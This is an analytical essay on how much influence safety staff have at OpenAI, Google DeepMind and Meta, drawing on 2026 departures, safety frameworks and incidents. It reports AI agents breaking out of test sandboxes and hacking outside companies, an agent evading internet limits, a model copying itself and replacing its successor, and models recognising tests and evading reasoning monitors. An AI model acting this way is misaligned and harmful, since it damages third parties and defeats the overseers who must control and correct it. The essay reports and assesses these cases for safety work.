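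That reply was misleading if it meant that nobody at OpenAI did safety work. The company still had a Safety Systems team, and people from the closed teams often moved to other parts of the company. But a researcher who moves to a product group might no longer get to choose her own problems or have a manager who will argue for her compute.

The number of departures was large for such a small field. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left within months, Fortune (2024) reported. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

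People gave different reasons for leaving, and some are better evidence than others of what a newcomer could achieve. Leike objected to how OpenAI ran its safety work, where he lacked compute and could not change the company's priorities. A less senior researcher would probably have had even more trouble.

Kokotajlo and Saunders left mainly because they no longer trusted the leadership. Kokotajlo said he had lost trust in its ability to handle AGI responsibly. Saunders did not believe OpenAI would do so if left to itself, although he thought every company in the industry had similar incentives to rush. He also testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. That is a good reason to distrust the managers who allowed it, but it also suggests that, with their permission,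 one capable security engineer could have made a large difference.

Others said they wanted to do different work. John Schulman, another co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, and said OpenAI's leaders had supported such research. Miles Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, wanted to publish more freely and be independent of the industry. These two departures are weaker evidence against OpenAI, though people who leave on good terms have reasons to be tactful.

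Less is known about the most recent cases. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left earlier in 2026. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר* adds that the company accused them of sharing it with outside security contacts. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, or OpenAI may have punished them for raising an alarm, and the difference matters to an evaluator who expects to discuss dangerous findings with outside experts.

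### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during an internal test of how well they could exploit software weaknesses. They were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages and used it to work their way to a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws.

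METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had first said they were looking for the answers.

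OpenAI had just described new safeguards for models that work on long tasks, but it left them off for this test to measure what the models could do. Safety staff had built these safeguards, which might have stopped the attack. At least in this incident, the problem may have been a lack of authority over internal testing more than a lack of safety research.

After the attack, some experts thought the models might have reached a risk category for which OpenAI's own safety policy calls for a temporary halt, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing to selected customers a version that refuses advanced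 cyber requests.

In between, OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's 18 August report, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

OpenAI imposed a second round of restrictions a month later. On 20 September an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

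OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. Reuters (2026) reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The sacrifice was modest, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new flagship.

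The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra must have come from the evaluators who tested it, so they had at least that much influence. It's unclear whether they also recommended shelving the model, or who made the decision. Their part in the training pauses is harder to see, because an attack on another company and an escape from internet controls would have alarmed most managers without the safety team's help. Anthropic's training delay was different, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. OpenAI has shown that it will stop after an incident, but it hasn't yet shown that its safety staff can make it stop before one.

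### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson made much the same criticism when he resigned from the Safety Systems team at the start of October 2026, explaining his reasons in an essay for The Atlantic. According to Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, he had led the drafting of the current version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. He was therefore probably among the people who knew most about what the company understood of its models' dangers when it released them.

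Robinson blames the company's culture. Under what it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its protections. Robinson argues that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. If one of them is an irreversible loss of control, the company may not get another chance. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's approach starts from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise.

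Robinson's best example is the incident of 20 September. OpenAI had improved its security after the July attack, but another model still got out. A monitoring system was meant to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Robinson contrasts this with a nuclear power station, whose designers assume that equipment will break and people will make mistakes, and add enough layers of protection that one error doesn't cause a disaster. He wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from such fields. He also wants new science showing that models will behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much more capable ones.

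OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving real-time monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It said it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The events of August and September support its claim about pausing and holding back, but they also fit Robinson's complaint, because most of the restrictions followed a failure.

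Robinson's essay is stronger evidence against the way frontier companies work than against OpenAI in particular. He points out that Anthropic also admitted to disabling protections by mistake, through wrong settings, and he does not treat such lapses as unique to one company. He also describes the limits of a senior policy job at OpenAI. He wrote the rules and the reports for years, but still concluded that he could not get the company to take enough care between launches.

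### Christiano's seat on the board

Paul Christiano joined the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI on 9 September 2026, less than a month before Robinson left, and took a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the board of the commercial company, according to Raj (2026), in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit.

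In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He argues that recursive self-improvement may soon continue without human researchers and could then become very fast. He also says that companies train their agents to get as much reward as possible, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is no longer only theoretical.

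He does not think OpenAI, or the industry in general, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes the company could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He says his decision is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He found other committee members, the rest of the board and the company's leaders serious about these issues. He also tells outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

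A committee member who understands the technical work should make it easier for an evaluator's warning to reach someone with power. The committee, led by Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, as TechCrunch reported and Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* repeated. But the July attack happened during an internal test and the September escape during training, so a veto over releases would not have prevented either. Christiano also advises the American government on AI, but has agreed to stay out of its work on OpenAI and on evaluating models.

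### The training losses and Pachocki's proposal

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures on the training progress of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. Pachocki proposed that developers use them to agree on limits.

The figures measure how well a model predicts text during pretraining. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on up to *q*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

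*L* = −(ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*ₙ) / *n*

A lower *L* means better predictions. OpenAI measures it on code from its internal systems that the models did not see in training. The percentages below are the geometric average of the probabilities that a model assigned to the correct tokens, assuming *L* uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | *L* | Average probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
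|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | new results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | further large gains, of unknown kinds |

Small changes in *L* have therefore come with large changes in what models can do, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. That milestone could be a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent.

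He lists several weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. Perplexity also misses gains made after pretraining, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable by training them to reason for longer.

The coverage cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) mentioned no other developer agreeing to the idea, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from rivals. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for making a real sacrifice.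 He also quoted Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI because he distrusted its leaders, thanking them for sharing more than Anthropic had.

Pachocki doesn't mention the safety teams playing any part in the disclosure. As chief scientist, he could have decided on it with only Altman. His proposal would still give safety researchers more power if developers adopted it, because a company could not go past the limit until monitoring research had succeeded. Managers would also have a strong reason to press those researchers to declare success early.

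The same figures give some idea of how much OpenAI may be adding to the race. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times faster. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki expects to bring further large gains would take about five or six months. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing some of the work. He also doubts that AI will speed up alignment and monitoring as much as it could speed up pretraining.

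METR used a different measure when it found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as a year earlier, so the two numbers don't show which company accelerated more. Both companies are moving fast enough that a safety hire at either should take the harm from speeding up AI (*a*) seriously.

### Whether influence at OpenAI lasts long enough to matter

OpenAI is among the leading AI companies, so *p*, the chance that the outcome depends on its systems, is about as high as at any other company. People who disagree about its safety jobs, including those who have argued over whether job boards should list them, mostly disagree about *r*, how much one more person could reduce the risk.

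On a pessimistic reading, safety staff at OpenAI lose influence too easily. Leike had a public promise, a co-founder working with him and a team of about 25, and he still couldn't get enough compute. Robinson wrote the company's safety framework and left because he thought the company was careless. A new employee will have less standing than either of them, and her team may not exist in two years.

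The same departures could also make a safety job at OpenAI more valuable. The company has to replace the experienced people who leave, and the next candidate in line may be much weaker or care less about catastrophic risk. Somebody who stays could also gain seniority quickly. According to Bot Mutiny, Robinson counted himself among the longest-serving employees after three and a half years, although OpenAI's rapid hiring must be part of the reason.

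The two readings can be compared with some invented numbers. Suppose *r* would be 10 at a steadier company. At OpenAI it would be 25 if the hire kept her influence, because the work there is more neglected, and 2 if she lost it early. If *h* is the probability that she keeps it, and the other terms are equal, OpenAI is the better choice when

25*h* + 2(1 − *h*) > 10

which requires *h* to be above about 35%. For a team like Superalignment, which depended on large amounts of compute and a single senior protector, 35% looks optimistic. But some work remains useful after the team has gone. If losing her influence would still leave her with an *r* of 6, because she had already repaired a security hole or built a monitor that others kept running, *h* needs to be only 21%.

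The case for joining OpenAI is therefore stronger in security, monitoring and evaluation. Altman and Brockman said in 2024 that they valued testing, and the incidents of 2026 made the need for this work obvious. An engineer who gets a monitor to shut down a runaway model has done something useful even if she leaves the next year. She would still need the authority to have her safeguards switched on during internal tests, where such safeguards were missing in July.

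The case is weaker for alignment researchers whose projects need several years of steady compute. They can partly protect themselves by publishing early, as the Superalignment team did with its December 2023 paper. A policy writer has less protection. Robinson's framework is still in force without him, but the people who stayed decide how strictly OpenAI applies it.

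## Google DeepMind: a safety team inside a very large corporation

Google DeepMind has had a team working on AGI safety since well before Rohin Shah, who now leads it, joined the company. Shah told 80,000 Hours that DeepMind never needed to fund such a team, and he takes its choice to do so as a sign that it cares about safety. A newcomer there has less reason to fear losing her team than she would at OpenAI, which closed its Superalignment team after ten months. However, a few researchers may have less influence at a corporation as large as Google.

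### Xu's case for sending more people to Google

In 2024 Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that too many safety researchers might be joining Anthropic and too few Google DeepMind. One reason he gave was that Google might build the strongest models. Another was that Google has its own computers, while Anthropic rented them from companies such as Amazon, which might one day start a rival AI project and stop renting out most of their computers.

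Researchers might prefer Anthropic anyway, because its stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place to work. But choosing jobs this way won't necessarily distribute researchers where they would reduce risk most. Xu had also heard that many joined Anthropic without considering Google, though he had no first-hand evidence. Location was no longer a good reason to rule Google out, since it had recently set up a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, with members such as Alex Turner.

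The argument is strongest if an extra researcher adds less to a large team than to a small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has 80 safety researchers and Google has 20, that both companies are equally likely to matter, and that a team's usefulness equals the square root of its size. One more researcher would raise the usefulness of Anthropic's team from 8.94 to 9.00 and of Google's from 4.47 to 4.58, which is about twice the increase.

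One commenter on *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* disputed the assumption that each new researcher adds less than the last, arguing that each might add more because strong researchers who work together learn from one another. The commenter also guessed that Anthropic gave each safety researcher more computing power, and argued that Google was harder to influence because of its size and bureaucracy. Another commenter said the answer depends on whether safety at a company fails at its weakest link or has several layers of protection.

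Xu had already conceded that politics and bureaucracy might make researchers less productive at Google. He thought this mattered most if a researcher's impact comes mainly from her own research, which he considered possible but not very plausible. His case therefore depends heavily on safety staff influencing the rest of the company, which his critics doubted they could do.

The critic who thought only Anthropic had enough well-meaning people for its culture to be fixed had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence both companies. To change his mind, someone at Google DeepMind would have to show that they understood how an organisation's decision-making can be fake, and explain why they still thought their own company's could improve. He doubted that Shah or Neel Nanda, whom Xu had thanked for inspiring the post, could say enough in public, because of confidentiality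 and internal politics. Those limits make the disagreement hard for outsiders to settle.

Google DeepMind also had defenders, one of whom thought it had done more than Anthropic on international coordination. Hassabis had supported a "CERN for AI", a shared international project modelled on the European physics laboratory, and the company's governance team had written about similar proposals. But this defender admitted that Google makes the final decisions, so it was unclear how much the views of Hassabis or the governance team would affect them.

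### What has held up since 2024

Google's models are close to the best available, though not clearly ahead. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, the model ranks third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent comparison of models, and first on the same firm's index for coding agents. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged Google's October model a substantial advance but still preferred OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Xu claimed only that Google could plausibly build the best models, and that remains true.

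His worry about Anthropic's rented computers has not come true so far, since Anthropic still has enough computing power to compete at the frontier. Google trained Argon on its own chips, but it still faces shortages. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis said that memory chips were scarce and that the company had to divide its machines between training models and serving users. Safety researchers have to compete with both uses for computing power.

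In *Career Update* (2025), Nicholas Carlini says he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years because DeepMind's leaders had made security papers much harder to get approved. This seems to weaken the argument that published research is useful wherever it is done. Carlini praised his colleagues and direct managers. Although he seemed to outsiders to publish without trouble, he did so only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say", which a junior researcher probably couldn't do. He also acknowledges that Anthropic gave him assurances it might not give to others.

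Hassabis told Albergotti that commercial pressure now keeps companies from sharing some of their research, which he called a shame but understandable. Google DeepMind still publishes on safety, including papers on testing models for dangerous capabilities and for stealth, and Shah thinks it has done more of this than most companies. For a candidate, *e* will depend on her subject and on who has to approve her papers.

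Even someone Xu has persuaded may not find a job at Google DeepMind. In his summary of the Shah interview, recorded in December 2025, Wiblin reports that the company was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Part of the imbalance Xu noticed may therefore come from Google's hiring budget rather than researchers' preferences. If many good people apply for a few posts, the next candidate in line will also be better, which lowers *r*.

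### Getting a safety change into Gemini

A current headcount for Google DeepMind's safety staff is hard to find, but Shah describes part of the structure. He runs the AGI safety and alignment team, while a separate team tests how persuasive the models are. His manager, Anca Dragan, began as head of safety and now also helps lead Gemini's post-training, the stage that shapes how a finished model behaves. She has kept a public role in safety and co-wrote *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents the company's approach to its October model.

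Shah's team has no veto. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells Dragan. If she agrees, she takes the matter one step higher and recommends against the launch. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule them all. Shah disagrees that the team needs a veto, because he sees its job as giving decision-makers the right information, not fighting them. That approach is reasonable with managers who listen, but it leaves the team little recourse if they don't.

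A good warning can get lost at any layer. If three people in turn each have an 80% chance of accepting a sound warning, it gets through only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). The real odds should be better, because Pichai is more likely to listen to a senior manager than to a researcher he has never met. Dragan's position is therefore valuable to the team, much as Sutskever's was to Superalignment, and her departure could do damage similar to his.

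The technical obstacles may matter more from day to day. Google has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini that meets perhaps a hundred requirements, including running fast, handling many languages and following instructions. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage something else, so the company can make only a few such changes at a time. Filters outside the model are much easier to update, but they can't solve every problem. Shah advises people to treat the company as if it were apathetic, even though he thinks it does care. He suggests bringing it an exact proposal and showing that nothing else will suffer.

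For this reason his team now needs people who will "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who want to write an elegant paper, so the work involves more software engineering than it did two years earlier. An engineer who succeeds can have a very large effect, since the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users in August, according to Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026). A theorist who wants to work on a distant problem may have a harder time.

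Shah considers catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI pursues goals of its own, plausible enough to work on but unlikely. In December 2025, he thought the next step in scaling up models was still safe. A researcher who shares Christiano's estimate of a 15% risk within three years could still work well with him, but they might disagree about what is urgent.

She can't count on persuading her colleagues by argument either. Google DeepMind used to ask its researchers what had changed their minds about safety. Shah recalled that, with about one exception, they named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4.

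### A conglomerate compared with a startup

Google can pay for AI research out of its other businesses, whereas Anthropic has to earn or raise nearly everything it spends. For years this protected DeepMind from pressure to contribute to Google's profits. Albergotti reports that DeepMind is now central to Google's main products, so it has lost much of that protection. Google could still survive a long delay to a model more easily than a company that sells little else, but a safety team gains from this only if Google's leaders are willing to accept such a delay.

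The parent company can also overrule the laboratory on matters far from research. Turner, whom Xu had mentioned as an attraction of the Bay Area team, resigned in about July 2026. According to thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the American Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. Thezvi adds that Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on condition that nothing like this would happen. Turner's failure to stop a government contract is weak evidence about whether he could have made Gemini safer. But if a founder's condition of sale didn't hold, a new employee shouldn't rely on the laboratory's informal promises about how Google will use her work.

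Pay at Google and Anthropic used to differ more than it does now. Google's employees receive publicly traded shares, which they can sell once the shares vest. Staff at a private startup usually have to wait for the company to arrange a sale or list its shares, and may hesitate to leave or speak out while they wait. Anthropic's stock market listing narrows this gap, although employees often can't sell immediately after a listing. The listing also leaves Anthropic exposed to public shareholders, as Google already is.

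The value of Anthropic's shares depends almost entirely on AI, while the value of Google's also depends on advertising and other products. A costly delay to a model could therefore hurt an Anthropic employee's savings more than a Google employee's, which gives her a stronger financial reason to oppose it. Nobody has shown that this incentive affects decisions, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay.

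Google's size is only part of the reason safety work there is slow. Shah thinks most AI companies can make only a few safety changes at a time, because each has to fit many requirements into one model. Anthropic's advantage is probably greater in decisions about publication and the use of its models, where no parent company can intervene.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. The first version came out in May 2024 and version 3.1 in April 2026. The latest version adds lower "tracked" levels, which prompt staff to assess and reduce a risk before it becomes critical. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk), it also raises the security standard for misuse risks to guard against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.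 A security engineer can cite that published standard when requesting funding for security work.

Critics called the first version of the framework weak because it never used the word "commit". Shah thinks it described what Google would actually do. He says the company is so cautious about its public statements that he trusts them more than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause, which supports his point. But a framework that promises little is easy to follow, and it gives a policy writer less to hold her managers to.

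Google doesn't require a full set of dangerous-capability tests before every launch. Shah argues that such a rule would push evaluators to hurry, and that AI improves smoothly enough for the company to rely on an earlier model's results if it sets its warning thresholds well below the point of danger. The exception, he says, is a model's tendency to misbehave, which can change a lot between versions. He also says that a misaligned model is more dangerous inside the company, where it has more permissions, than after release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which supports his claim. His case for using older results is weaker if AI has begun to speed up its own development, because a safety margin that lasted six months in 2025 may now last only two.

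The main dispute over whether Google follows its framework concerns Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in late 2025. Mowshowitz complained that the threshold for what counts as dangerous help with weapons seemed to rise whenever a model came near it. He also objected that Google had ruled out a critical level of cyber capability based partly on a test whose results it didn't publish. The model had solved 11 of 12 challenges in another cyber test, one of them by an unintended shortcut.

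Shah replied that Google had counted the shortcut as a success, and that the unpublished test was reliable enough for the decision although staff were still developing it. He said that if Google had published the details, it would have had to explain every later change. He also said the report's main purpose is to record that Google has formally judged the model safe, rather than to let outsiders check the work. None of this shows that Google broke its own rules, but outsiders have to take its word that it followed them, which is a poor position for a company that wants to be trusted.

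Google disclosed far more about its next big model in the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers outside testing and AI control, meaning measures that limit the damage a model can do even if its aims are bad. Thezvi welcomed the length but often couldn't tell what the scores meant. He also found that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead. Safety staff have plenty to do in response to the finding that Argon can often evade monitors that read its written reasoning if it has a motive to, although this makes it worse at hard tasks.

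### The test that reached three real companies

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a hacking exercise run by Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models. The model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, and Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model guessed passwords until it got into one company's systems. It got into the other two companies' systems with login details it found in a public repository.

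Gemini stopped once it detected that it had entered real companies. Claude did not stop in the similar tests that Anthropic disclosed, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). This is mildly encouraging about how Google trains its models, though there were only three cases. The incident is less encouraging about Google's supervision, because the company learned of the break-ins from Irregular only in late July, about two months after they happened, according to TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*.

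Google said nothing publicly about the test until 18 September, when it confirmed a report in The Wall Street Journal. Anthropic had announced its own break-ins on 30 July. Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, since the model reached the internet and guessed a stranger's password. Google's security staff did contact the companies and work with Irregular on changes to its procedures. An evaluator considering a job there should ask who decided whether to tell the public, and whether the safety team had a say.

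### Hassabis on slowing down, and the release of Neon

Hassabis has long sounded uneasy about the speed of AI development. Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026) reported in February that he said he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer if it had been up to him. In July he proposed an American standards body, funded by the industry and modelled on FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, developers would share new models with the body 30 days before launch, and it could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. The scheme would be voluntary at first and compulsory later.

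Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom thezvi quotes, objected that the proposal has no plan for what to do once a model proves dangerous. The possible slowdown is at least the beginning of a plan, though Hassabis does not say what would trigger it. On 1 December, Hassabis backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called AI regulation and governance very important, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

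Google's releases show some caution. On 30 September it released Argon only to a limited group, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But Neon, which began rolling out on 18 November, was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, by Free Press Journal's count. Google says Neon acted outside its assigned task in 0.09% of cases in safety tests, a figure nobody outside Google had verified. If the same rate held in ordinary use, a million tasks would include 900 such cases, most of them presumably harmless.

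Neon came out 12 days before Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, so Google was not taking advantage of a rival's pause. Anthropic had also released two models that month. The companies differ more in what they did next, since Google does not seem to have announced a matching delay.

Hassabis wants a slowdown that binds everyone, and Shah also generally prefers industry standards to steps one company takes alone. Someone who joins Google DeepMind to make it slow down even if others don't may therefore find few allies, even on the safety team. They would probably get more support for designing tests that a standards body could require of every developer.

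## Meta: safety work under leaders who doubt catastrophic risk

Hassabis wants a slowdown that binds every developer, but Mark Zuckerberg thinks the industry doesn't need one. In a 15 September 2026 post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he wrote that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to go at a safe pace. Someone who joins Meta because she fears that humans will lose control of AI should expect to work for people who worry about it much less. This matters a great deal in some safety roles and hardly at all in others.

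### What Meta's leaders have said

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left around the end of 2025 to start a company. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that warnings about AI threatening humanity were nonsense.

Zuckerberg has been more careful. In 2024 he said on a podcast that a large enough jump in capabilities might make it unsafe to publish a model's weights, according to Fortune (2025). In July 2025 he accepted that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. But a month earlier, in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, he had told staff he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way".

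Zuckerberg set out his views most fully in a 6,500-word essay that Meta published alongside a small open model on 10 August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). He wants advanced AI to be "broadly distributed", with a personal agent for everyone (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). He thinks safety comes from checks and balances, so if one AI can hack computer systems, everyone should have an AI that can protect their own. He also objects to companies that train more advanced models and don't release them (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*).

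Platformer, a technology newsletter, rightly objected that the essay turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control the systems. Spreading AI widely may help when a person uses it to attack others, because the victims can have the same AI. It doesn't help if the AI disobeys its users, since everyone would then have an AI that disobeys them.

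In his September post, Zuckerberg gave two reasons why companies will be careful without an agreement. Users won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and companies are liable for the harm they cause. Both incentives are real, but liability deters companies less as the possible harm grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and the company is worth $1.5 trillion. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $150 million. If a delay would cost it $500 million, it has a financial reason to launch, even though the world would be better off if it waited.

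He also wrote that Meta had committed most of its computing power to products that serve people, not to "racing towards recursive self-improvement" (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). If Meta keeps this commitment, a safety hire there would add less to the race (*a*), but Meta would also be less likely to build the system that matters most (*p*).

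### The safety framework before and after April 2026

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025 and replaced it on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Under the first version, staff had to "Stop" when a model reached the critical threshold and could not release a model at the high threshold. The new version changes these instructions to "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations".

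The new wording is only partly a retreat. Meta may continue developing a critical model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", so the rule could still stop a project. But the company promises its tightest controls on such a model's weights only as far as is "commercially practicable", which gives a manager an easy way to refuse a security engineer's request.

Other changes made the framework stricter. A model used to reach the upper thresholds only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it generally need only "substantially contribute" to one. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it tests for, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It did so a few months after LeCun left, though the timing doesn't show that he had been the obstacle.

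### What Meta found in its own models

Meta applied the new framework to Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised AI division. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, evaluators could not rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so they rated it high risk before safeguards. The finished system refused or safely answered 98% of requests in a test of dangerous biology questions, above the framework's example minimum of 80%. This was the best result among the models Meta compared from four companies.

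The loss of control results were less reassuring. The Agentic Misalignment test gives a model a task, threatens its goal or its continued existence, and measures how often it does something harmful. Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 51.4%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The framework gives 50% as an example of the highest rate Meta would accept. Meta published that limit in the same month as the result, so it may have known the score when it chose the limit.

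Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Meta's Muse Spark often copied itself to another server and replaced its successor when strongly prompted to achieve its goal. The model also recognised tests more often than any other Apollo had seen, and Apollo warned that this made good behaviour hard to interpret. Meta released the model anyway, arguing that the scenarios were artificial. Its assistant could not yet act as an agent, so the decision was defensible for that product.

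In July Meta let outside developers build agents with an improved model. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the two versions:

| What the test measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions when its goal or existence is under threat | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Successful attacks using instructions hidden in data | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Successful attempts to talk it past its safety rules | 25.2% | 0.5% |
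| Honesty under pressure | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Ability to discover and overcome limits in its surroundings | 29.3% | 55.1% |

The first four rows show large improvements between reports less than three months apart. The last row is a reason for caution, because a model that understands its surroundings better may also be better at recognising a test. Agentic Misalignment is a public benchmark, and Muse Spark suspected a test about ten times as often on public benchmarks as on Meta's private ones (19.8% against 2.0%). Meta found that this awareness had affected behaviour in only 3 of the 20 evaluations it checked. The fall from 47.7% to 1.1% therefore probably reflects a real improvement, though perhaps a smaller one.

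### The delay and the hacking incident

Zuckerberg's best evidence that a company can restrain itself is Meta's delay of a Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security". He said Meta had not asked its rivals to wait. The delay was longer than the six weeks Anthropic planned to delay training, but Meta was delaying a release and could presumably keep training. Mathur and ETV Bharat don't identify the model or the problems Meta was fixing, so it's impossible to tell whether safety staff persuaded Meta to wait or the product wasn't ready.

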